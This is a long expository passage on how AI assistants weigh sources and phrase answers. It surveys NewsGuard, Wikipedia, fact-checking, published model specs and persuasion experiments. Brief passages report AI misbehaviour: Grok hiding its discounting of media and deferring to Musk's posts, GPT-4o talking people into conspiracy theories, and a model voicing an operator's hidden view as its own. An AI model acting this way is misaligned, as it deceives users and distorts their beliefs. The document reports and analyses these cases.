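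The FTC called the accusations "untethered from both law and fact", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In its order rejecting the petition, the FTC assumed that the First Amendment protects some of NewsGuard's work. But it found that NewsGuard had not shown that the FTC took action serious enough to deter NewsGuard from speaking, or that the FTC made the demand because of NewsGuard's speech.

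In April 2026 the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing clients' money based on views about the accuracy of news reporting or adherence to journalistic standards, unless a client explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for records as unnecessary. The Washington Times (2026) described the settlement as a promise not to collude in using ratings firms. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* welcomed the end of the investigation, but NewsGuard told the court that the settlement had widened the retaliation against it by cutting it off from more customers.

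A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing that the financial burden restricts its speech, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). By early October, the appeal judges had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm it had suffered, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported. The settlements bind advertising groups, not AI developers, but a developer that licenses NewsGuard's ratings now takes a political risk, and one that avoids them for that reason lets the government influence its source policy.

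### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of sources that they have repeatedly argued about. An editor sums up each discussion and puts the source in a category such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" or "deprecated" (almost never to be cited). Editors can rate a source as reliable for one subject and unreliable for another, a difference that cannot be seen in NewsGuard's total score.

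Wikipedia's editors deprecated the Daily Mail in 2017 and Newsmax in 2020, but narrowly decided against deprecating China Daily in 2021. They therefore rank China Daily above Newsmax, as NewsGuard does. This agreement only weakly supports either ranking, because the editors and NewsGuard's journalists apply similar standards and read much of the same press coverage.

The list influences assistants mainly through Wikipedia's articles, which developers use to train their models and assistants often cite. It largely determines which news outlets those articles can rely on. If the editors misjudge an outlet, the mistake is hard to trace from an assistant's answer, because the answer cites a Wikipedia article and not the list.

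### Licensing deals with publishers

AI companies also pay some publishers for their content. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp and the Guardian, among others. Such agreements can let the company train models on articles, show summaries with links, or both.

*Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, tested four AI tools on 100 news queries and examined more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers and never used the BBC, which IPPR describes as the UK's most popular and trusted news outlet. The BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content. Gemini never used the BBC either, but Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview. Google owns both products, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a judgment about the BBC's accuracy. A more likely reason is that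 publishers could keep their content out of Gemini's answers without leaving Google's search results.

Licensing explains only part of the pattern. The Guardian was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%, which its contract with OpenAI cannot explain. The Sun appeared in 1% of ChatGPT's answers, even though its owner, News Corp, has a contract with OpenAI. The Guardian's website has no paywall, which may matter as much as its contract. With only 100 queries, the test can show only large gaps between outlets.

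A contract also does not guarantee that an assistant will credit the publisher correctly. In a test the Columbia Journalism Review published in March 2025, researchers gave eight chatbots excerpts from 20 publishers' articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, including some about publishers with contracts. Developers have since replaced those models, so the error rate is out of date.

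### One post through Meta's fact-checking programme

In a fact-check partnership, a platform pays or credits professional fact-checkers and acts on their verdicts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run the largest one since 2016. The programme has ended in the United States but continues in other countries, including Mexico.

Suppose a Facebook user in Mexico posts that this year's flu vaccine gives children the flu. Other users report the post as false, and Meta's software detects comments that express disbelief. Meta puts the post in a queue for its fact-checking partners, who can also choose posts that nobody has flagged. Most partners are certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires them to be nonpartisan and to publish their sources, funding and corrections.

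A fact-checker at one of these organisations looks for the origin of the claim, reads the research and may call a specialist. She then publishes an article and chooses "False" from Meta's list of verdicts, which also includes "Altered", "Partly False" and "Missing Context".

Meta then adds a label to the post linking to her article, and its software looks for copies and labels those too. Meta also warns people who try to share the post and shows it to far fewer users. The penalty depends on the verdict. A "Partly False" rating reduces distribution less, and a "Missing Context" rating mainly adds a label. Accounts that repeatedly share false posts lose reach and can lose advertising income.

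A user who disagrees can correct the post or appeal to the fact-checking organisation that gave the verdict. Meta sets the penalty but does not decide the appeal, so the user cannot complain to anyone who is responsible for both the verdict and the penalty.

An assistant may find a fact-check through an ordinary search, or its developer may use ClaimReview, a tag that lets software read which claim a fact-checker examined and what the verdict was. Many of Meta's fact-checking partners have received a large part of their income from it, so when Meta ends a programme, assistants may also have fewer new fact-checks to find.

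### How often fact-checkers agree

How often fact-checkers agree depends heavily on which claims researchers compare. Chloe Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared verdicts from PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker on American politicians. The two rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they usually agreed about obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often about statements in the middle, such as those PolitiFact rated "Half True".

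Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and the fact-checking website Snopes had examined. About three in ten had different ratings, mostly because the organisations use different scales. After the researchers adjusted for small differences, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

Agreement was lower when researchers chose the claims. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers rate the same 207 articles, which Facebook's software had selected for possible checking. All three chose the same category for only about half the articles, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

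These findings are compatible, because organisations that choose their own claims tend to choose ones they can settle. A platform's queue contains many posts that are harder to settle, and many of the questions people ask an assistant are harder too. An assistant can treat a "False" verdict from several fact-checkers as strong evidence if they did not all rely on the same specialist. It should treat a verdict in the middle of the scale mainly as a reason to read the article.

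### The dispute over the BMJ's investigation

In November 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran some of the sites in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. Brook Jackson, who had worked there for two weeks, alleged that the company had falsified data, employed poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up on side effects. Ventavia's sites had about 1,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 participants.

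Readers soon found that Facebook was warning them about the article or making it harder to share. Lead Stories, one of Meta's American partners, had rated it "Missing Context". In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the BMJ's editors called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". They said Lead Stories had identified no false statements in the investigation, had described the journal as a "news blog", and had published the fact-check at a web address containing "hoax-alert". The BMJ appealed to Lead Stories, which kept its rating.

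Lead Stories replied that it had never called the investigation false, but that people were sharing it as proof that the whole trial was worthless, which the reported problems did not show. Its editor said Meta had created the "Missing Context" verdict for content that is true but could mislead people. The editor added that Meta wrote the warnings, which could sound too aggressive. Meta referred complaints about the verdict back to the fact-checkers.

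The fact-checker had a point, because many readers could draw a false conclusion from the investigation even if every sentence in it was accurate. But the BMJ had a point too, because the label was on its work and not on the posts that drew that conclusion, and few users would have read it as a comment on other people's inferences. An assistant that avoided every article with a fact-checker's warning would have missed an important report about failures in a vaccine trial, which is the kind of evidence it needs to notice institutional error. It would do better to record the verdict with the exact claim that the fact-checker examined.

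### The end of Meta's programme in the United States

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that experts have their own biases, which had affected what they chose to check and how. He argued that too much of what they checked was legitimate political speech, and that the labels and reduced distribution had turned a source of information into a tool of censorship. Zuckerberg went further, saying the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased".

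Fact-checkers from around the world replied in an open letter through the International Fact-Checking Network. They said that Meta itself had required its partners to be nonpartisan and had checked that they were. They also denied censoring anyone, saying that Meta alone decided what happened to a post and had exempted politicians from the programme. The reply is strong on censorship, since Meta could have kept the labels and dropped the penalties. It is weaker on the choice of topics, because a fact-checker can get every verdict right and still check one party's claims more often than the other's, and a rule against partisanship does not show whether that happened.

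Before expanding Community Notes abroad, Meta asked for advice from its Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions. In March 2026 the Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* found that notes could improve discussion if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but could be dangerous in repressive states, some elections and conflicts. Just Security pointed out that the Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. Tech Policy Press reported that the Board also doubted whether notes could be a platform's main defence against misinformation. Meta responded by promising to consider the Board's criteria for choosing countries.

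On 9 September 2026 Meta announced that it was testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It hopes the notes will eventually replace fact-checking there, but it gave no date. The Oversight Board responded the next day by urging Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, one of Meta's fact-checking partners. The Board argued that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. If so, removing the fact-checkers would also weaken the notes, though it is unclear by how much.

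### How bad source choices show up

A developer can count an assistant's citations to detect whether it favors popular sources over reliable ones. In December 2025, the search-marketing company SE Ranking ran 50,807 health searches in Germany. YouTube accounted for 4.43% of all citations in Google's AI Overviews, more than any hospital, government or medical website. Google replied that 96% of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels, but those 25 videos accounted for less than 1% of the YouTube links. YouTube's lead is less alarming than it sounds, because the site hosts both teaching hospitals and people who sell supplements. A useful audit would record who made each video and check whether the assistant passed over a better but less popular source.

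National bias appears when people in different countries ask the same question. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends a yearly flu vaccine from six months of age, while Britain's National Health Service offers it routinely from the age of two. An assistant that ranks American bodies highest could give a British parent advice that her own doctor would not follow. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) instruct raters to represent people in their own region, which helps counter this bias but can also carry a region's shared mistakes into the ratings. A developer can run the same questions with different locations and languages, then check whether the cited bodies are responsible for the user's country.

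Paid influence on rankings can be hard to see. Brin and Page warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. Google now says that nobody can buy a better position in its ordinary results, but companies can pay consultants to help their pages rank higher and appear in assistants' answers. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal et al., 2024) reports that changes such as adding quotations and statistics increased the visibility of web pages in AI-generated answers by up to 40%. An assistant may also favour publishers that its developer pays under contract. Comparing its citations before and after a contract begins would show whether it does.

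The systems also differ in what a source can do about a bad judgment.

| System | What a source can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ranking | Ask for a review if staff have penalised the site; otherwise use help forums and occasional feedback forms | Google |
| NewsGuard's score | Comment before publication, or submit a complaint that NewsGuard publishes | NewsGuard |
| Wikipedia's list | Ask for a new public discussion | Volunteer editors |
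| Licensing deal | Negotiate a contract | The AI company and the publisher |
| Meta's fact-checks | Correct the post or dispute the verdict | The organisation that gave the verdict |

None of these routes leads to an independent judge or covers the assistant's own choice of sources. A small medical society that disappears from an assistant's answers receives no notice and no score to dispute. It can find out only by asking the assistant many questions in its field and counting how often its work appears. A developer could help by publishing which sources its assistant cites most on each subject and by giving publishers an address for complaints.

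## Writing the rule and wording the answer

A developer that has chosen its sources still has to tell the model how to use them. Several large developers publish at least part of these instructions in documents called model specifications. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them. The hardest question is what an assistant should do when the evidence seems to contradict an official body, and the companies have answered it differently.

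### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, asked its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, a model should give the best arguments for each perspective and divide its attention according to each one's "level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally describe the laws and the range of views without taking a side, but it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

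OpenAI did not specify whose acceptance counts. Suppose 40% of the public but only 3% of specialists hold a view. A model that counts the public would give that view almost half of the answer, while one that counts specialists would give it a sentence. Specialists also usually accept a view because of the evidence, so a model that adds acceptance and evidence together partly counts the evidence twice. A clearer rule would count only specialists' acceptance and use it mainly where the model cannot judge the evidence well itself.

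The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. Objectivity is a default that users and business customers can change, but only by asking explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity should not shift with the feel of a conversation, and that an explicit request keeps any change visible. A parent whose wording suggests she distrusts vaccines should therefore get the same facts as any other parent.

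Text that the model finds through a web search has no authority by default, so the model should ignore a page that orders it to change its answer. This rule protects the model against commands but not against false endorsements, such as the page in Kumar and Chopra's example that labels the wrong closing time "verified".

For uncertain answers, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It gave the order but not the distances between them, and the distances determine when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −10 and −20 points, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. The average scores are then:

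- confident answer: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- hedged answer: 8p − 10(1 − p) = 18p − 10
- no answer: 0

Under these illustrative values, the model should decline to answer when p is below about 56%, hedge between 56% and 83%, and answer without hedging above 83%. If a confident error could injure someone and the penalty for it is 110 points instead of 20, the model should hedge until p reaches 98%. A single threshold for all subjects would therefore make an assistant hedge too much on film trivia or too little on drug doses.

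In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec to clarify how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to a need for good judgment in situations that instructions do not cover. The Spec still defaults to objectivity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that people can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

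In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in hard cases. Some of the older examples have the same problem, including one that teaches the model to answer "yes" when someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. An example in which a respected agency's advice conflicts with a large new trial would be much more useful to anyone writing a source policy.

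### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It says Claude's uncertainty should be calibrated, so that when Claude is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies. The constitution also treats disagreeing with experts, when there is good reason to, as part of seeking the truth.

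OpenAI's rule starts from reliable sources, while Anthropic's starts from the strength of the evidence. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a calibrated model would give heavy weight to a body with a good record and would seldom reach a very different view. But Anthropic's rule explicitly states what the model should do when that happens, and OpenAI's October 2025 text does not.

The drawback is that this approach depends on the model's calibration. A model that overrates its own reading of the studies will contradict official bodies too often, and it will sound reasonable when it does. It may also be easier to persuade. Askell and colleagues acknowledge the general trade-off: clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate, but they fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

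According to the constitution, rules make the most sense when errors are severe, when the model's judgment may not be robust, or when flexibility would reward people for manipulating the model. Maximum doses of common medicines meet all three conditions, so a developer could reasonably require the model to report the official figure every time. A fixed rule is a poor fit for newly published trials, because nobody can know in advance how good a trial will be.

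Anthropic also worries that training a model on narrow rules can give it the wrong idea of itself. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even if this does not help the person. A model trained on that rule might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to end every health answer with "consult the official guidance" could have the same effect.

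### Grok's prompts and Google's guidelines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has given its assistant Grok some of the most explicit instructions about sources. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, xAI blamed another unauthorised change and began publishing the prompts.

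Anyone could read the instructions xAI added for Grok in early July 2025. xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all sides when a question involved current events or statistics, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Grok did not need to tell the user about this assumption. xAI also told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

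Within days, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on X. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness. It later blamed a separate update, active for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of users' posts. The episode therefore does not show that the line about media bias caused the failure.

Grok 4, released the same week, had a second problem that bears more directly on deference. When users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI explained that because the model had no opinions of its own, it looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then instructed it to rely on independent analysis. A developer that tells a model to distrust one group of sources should also tell it which sources deserve more trust, or the model may defer to an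 authority that nobody intended.

The media instruction makes sense for opinion columns, which are often one-sided, but a model can easily confuse a columnist's view of a court ruling with a reporter's account of it. Telling Grok that it did not need to mention the assumption made things worse, because users could not know that an answer had discounted newspapers.

Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are more conventional. Where an error could seriously harm someone's health, Gemini should not give medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus, or with evidence-based practice. On subjective topics, it should offer a range of viewpoints unless the user asks for just one. The medical rule protects people from quack cures, but it gives the assistant little help when the consensus and the newest evidence conflict.

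### The US government's rule for the AI it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. Its purpose section warns that ideological biases built into models can distort their output, and calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most destructive ideologies. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

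Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers to favour ideological dogmas, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. ETO's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* notes that the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

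The first principle is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already ask of their models. One of the order's examples of bias is a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec includes almost the same question, about whether misgendering would be acceptable, and gives "Yes" as the correct answer.

In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to collect documents from vendors, such as a model's acceptable-use policy and summaries of its training and limits. Vendors must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies should not normally demand a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A company therefore shows compliance mostly by disclosing how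 it built and tested its model, rather than by passing an official test of truthfulness.

Neither document names anyone to settle what is true. In practice, the agency that bought the model decides whether the vendor has broken the contract, and the order lets the agency charge the vendor for removing the model. The vendor could challenge that decision as it could under any other contract, but a judge would then have to decide what counts as an ideological dogma. A commentary from the think tank Brookings raises the question of what freedom from such dogmas means in practice.

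A rule this vague can influence a company without anyone enforcing it. A vendor that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers that senior officials dislike, even accurate ones. Most developers would rather not maintain separate sets of facts for the government and everyone else, so the rule could also affect the answers ordinary users get.

### One question under five rules

Authoritative sources disagree on the empirical question of whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 scientists gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. In April the White House published a web page presenting the laboratory leak as the true origin. In June the World Health Organization's advisory group reported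 that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared.

The table shows how an assistant that followed each rule closely would probably answer.

| Rule | Likely answer | Main weakness on this question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A natural origin has more scientific support, but a laboratory leak gets substantial space | Unclear whether the CIA's acceptance counts as much as virologists' |
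| Anthropic's constitution | Claude's own estimate, perhaps "probably natural, but far from certain", with reasons | The estimate is only as good as Claude's calibration |
| Grok's July 2025 prompt | Whichever conclusion looks well substantiated after a search across all sides, with media opinion discounted | Depends heavily on what the search returns, and hides the discount |
| Google's Gemini guidelines | A range of viewpoints, since no source has settled the matter | May not tell the user which view has more support |
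| Federal purchasing order | Reliable information is incomplete and contradictory | The buyer has already published its own answer |

None of these rules would let an assistant present either origin as proven. They differ on whether it should say which is more likely, and on whose judgment to rely on if it does. The survey of scientists is the most useful single source on this question because it measures how far specialists agree, rather than reporting one body's conclusion. It still needs a caveat, since many of the scientists surveyed had read the same few papers.

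### Wording the answer

Two assistants can follow the same rule and leave users with different beliefs, depending on their wording. Four habits help.

**An assistant should state how strong the consensus is.** "Scientists agree" could mean that 60% of them agree or that 99% do. Words for probability are nearly as vague. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested phrases from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on people in 24 countries. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but readers typically took it to mean much less. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also included the number.

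This evidence counts against a default in OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, under which a model should express uncertainty in conversational language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Numbers also seem to do little harm to trust. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. OpenAI's default makes sense for percentages that the model would have to invent, but when a survey or a review has published a number, the assistant should give it and name the source.

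**An assistant should name the body and the evidence separately.** The claims "the health agency recommends it" and "three large trials found a benefit" can each be true without the other. Separating them lets a reader see whether several bodies rely on the same trial. It also keeps the answer useful for longer, because the trials remain the same if the agency changes its advice.

**Report dissent in proportion.** False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Derek Koehler (2016) told participants exactly how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions, and showed some participants a comment from one economist on each side. The paired comments made it harder for people to distinguish near-agreement from real division, even with the counts in front of them. Giving the numbers may therefore not undo the effect of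 two equally long paragraphs, so the assistant should also keep the minority's section short and say why most specialists reject its argument.

Leaving dissent out is also risky, because some objections turn out to be right. A user who later comes across a serious objection that the assistant never mentioned has reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

A rule for deference should separate facts from values. Whether a pesticide causes cancer is a factual question, but whether a small risk justifies banning it depends on what people care about. An assistant can defer to toxicologists about the risk and leave the decision about the ban to the user.

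### A poor answer and a better one

Suppose someone asks, "Are genetically modified foods safe to eat?" A poor answer might read:

> Experts say genetically modified foods are safe, and regulators have approved them. However, other scientists disagree, and the debate is ongoing. There are strong arguments on both sides, so it is important to do your own research and decide what feels right for you.

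The reader cannot tell who the experts are, how many disagree or what any of them found. "Both sides" wrongly suggests an even split. The last sentence also treats a safety question as a matter of personal preference and leaves the work to someone who asked for help with it.

A better answer could be only a little longer:

> The genetically modified foods now on sale are almost certainly safe to eat. In a 2014 Pew survey, 88% of members of a large US scientific society said such foods were safe, though most members do not study food. The best evidence is a 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences. It looked at animal studies and compared disease rates in North America, where people have eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people have eaten few of them. It found no sign of extra risk. A small group of scientists says there are too few long-term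 studies in people, and very small effects would indeed be hard to detect. Some people avoid these foods because they object to seed patents or herbicide use, and safety studies cannot settle those objections.

This version starts with the answer, so a reader who stops after one sentence gets the main point. It qualifies the 88% figure because a poll of scientists in general is weaker evidence than a poll of toxicologists. It also states which part of the critics' argument is correct. A cautious developer might object to "almost certainly", but replacing it with "current evidence suggests" would make a well-supported conclusion sound much less certain than it is.

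### What consensus messages do to beliefs

Telling people about a consensus changes what they think experts believe far more than what they believe themselves. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. Consensus messages raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. The first effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 71st, and the second to about the 55th.

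Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a larger test across 27 countries. They told participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of the consensus became more accurate, and their own belief in climate change and worry about it increased slightly, but their support for public action did not change. An assistant that reports a consensus is therefore unlikely to persuade many people who have already made up their minds.

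The messages can matter more when people badly misjudge what experts think. Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found that about 90% of Czech doctors trusted the Covid-19 vaccines, while most of the public thought only around half did. Giving people the correct figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the effect was still measurable nine months later, which is rare for a single sentence. It probably helped that the figure was specific and surprising, and that it came from doctors rather than the government.

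### What happens when an assistant argues

Unlike a one-line message, an assistant can also respond to a person's own reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, addressing that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

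In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers tested why this worked. When they told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence, the effect largely disappeared. Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well. These results suggest that the arguments persuaded people, rather than any special trust in machines. They also weaken the claim that users can't assess technical evidence themselves and can only pick an authority.

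But the method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *LLMs can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. A version without its safety training raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version did nearly the same. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy.

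When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied political conversations between AI models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer that wants an assistant to leave people better informed should therefore reward it for accuracy, not for changing minds.

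In all of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec permits that when a user asks for it, for example by writing "change my mind". Otherwise, the model may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but not try to talk the user out of it. An assistant that follows this rule will probably change fewer minds than the one in the 2024 experiment.

### The charge of paternalism

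Critics object that such rules manage people's beliefs for their own good. When a user asks a question, the company behind the assistant decides which conclusion she sees first and how much space opposing views get. She did not choose the company for its views on science, and she cannot see the rule being applied. The objection applies most clearly when an assistant leaves out evidence because it might mislead her, or tries to persuade her when she wanted only information.

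In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A developer that decides a question is settled makes the same kind of judgment. Someone who fears a drug's side effects more than the disease may reasonably want stronger proof of safety than the developer did. An assistant that tells them only that the question is settled has decided for them how much proof is enough.

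Both companies accept part of this. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy and their right to reach their own conclusions. The new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model undermines human agency, "risking paternalism or worse", when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should raise overlooked consequences and then let the person decide.

Defenders reply that an assistant still influences people when it holds back. OpenAI argued in the October 2025 Spec that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself an agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. False balance is not neutral either, since the paired comments in Koehler's experiment gave people a less accurate picture of what experts thought. A person who asks what specialists believe and gets a misleading answer has less control over her own conclusions.

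This reply succeeds against critics who want an assistant to stay silent or give every view equal space, but it does not show that all influence is equally acceptable. Telling a user that 97% of specialists hold a view, and why, leaves her free to disagree. Arguing with her for three rounds because a developer wants fewer people to hold her view is much harder to defend, even if every claim is true. Rudner's point also holds, but an assistant can largely address it by stating the size of a risk and the strength of the evidence instead of calling the question "settled".

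### How far disclosure and choice help

Disclosure lets outsiders check a company's rules. Journalists could quote Grok's line about media bias because xAI had published it, and critics can argue about OpenAI's wording because anyone can read it. Disclosure does much less for the person asking the question, who will probably never open a model specification. Even telling people about an influence while they are deciding may not weaken it. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people filling in forms about end-of-life care that the researchers had preselected one option to influence them, and the preselected option still had much the same effect.

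Published rules can also be incomplete. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but the promise does not cover training, where a model learns much of its deference. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one example from the October 2025 Spec, a business instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model gives that view as its own when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

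User choice answers the objection better when the user makes a specific request. Someone who asks for the strongest case against genetically modified food knows she is getting one side. A permanent setting is riskier because she may forget that she chose a "sceptical" assistant and, a year later, take its answers for a neutral summary. She will also have less access to the evidence that epistemic autonomy requires. A developer could let users choose the perspective, the level of detail and how much dissent to include, while still showing them the main evidence against their preferred view and a reminder of the setting they chose.

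## Testing which sources a model follows

A model may not follow a developer's rule about sources, even if the rule is carefully written. Training text, feedback and search results all affect which sources the model relies on, so the developer has to measure whether it follows the rule.

### The source-swap test

In the basic test, a tester gives a model two conflicting claims and changes only their named sources. Suppose one table gives 1962 as the year a bridge opened and another gives 1971. The tester has invented the bridge, so the model cannot know the answer. She first asks for the year without naming any sources and records the probability the model assigns to each answer. She then attributes 1962 to a county records office and 1971 to a social media user, and asks again. Many models favour a claim because of its position, so she runs both versions with the claims in each order.

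| Order | Probability of 1962, no sources | Probability of 1962, with sources | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 shown first | 62% | 79% | +17 |
| 1962 shown second | 46% | 69% | +23 |
| Average | 54% | 74% | +20 |

In this invented example, the effect of the sources is 20 points. A tester who ran only the first order and compared 79% with the 50% expected by chance would have estimated it at 29 points. Testers can also swap the names, so that the records office supports 1971, to check that the effect doesn't depend on the year.

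The shift does not show whether the model defers too much. Suppose the records office is right about such dates 90% of the time and the user 60%, with independent errors. When exactly one of them is right, it is the office in 36 cases out of 42, or about 86%. A model that gives the office's date a probability of 74% is deferring too little.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran this test on 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional entities such as people, buildings and events. The sources were also fictional, so that what a model had learned about a real newspaper could not affect the result. The four types of source were government agencies, newspapers, social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505, and ordinary people identified only by name.

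All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them preferred institutions (governments and newspapers) to individuals (ordinary people and social media users). The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second.

The researchers measured agreement between the models with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement on a ranking to 1 for identical rankings. For m models ranking n sources, the formula is

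W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

S is the sum of the squared differences between each source type's rank total and the average total. If all 13 models ranked the four source types identically, the totals would be 13, 26, 39 and 52, S would be 845, and W would be 1.

The models' W was 0.74. W would be about 0.80 if every model ranked the two institutions on top but the models split evenly on the order within the top two and within the bottom two. The score of 0.74 is therefore good evidence that models rank institutions above individuals, but weak evidence that they agree on ranking governments above newspapers.

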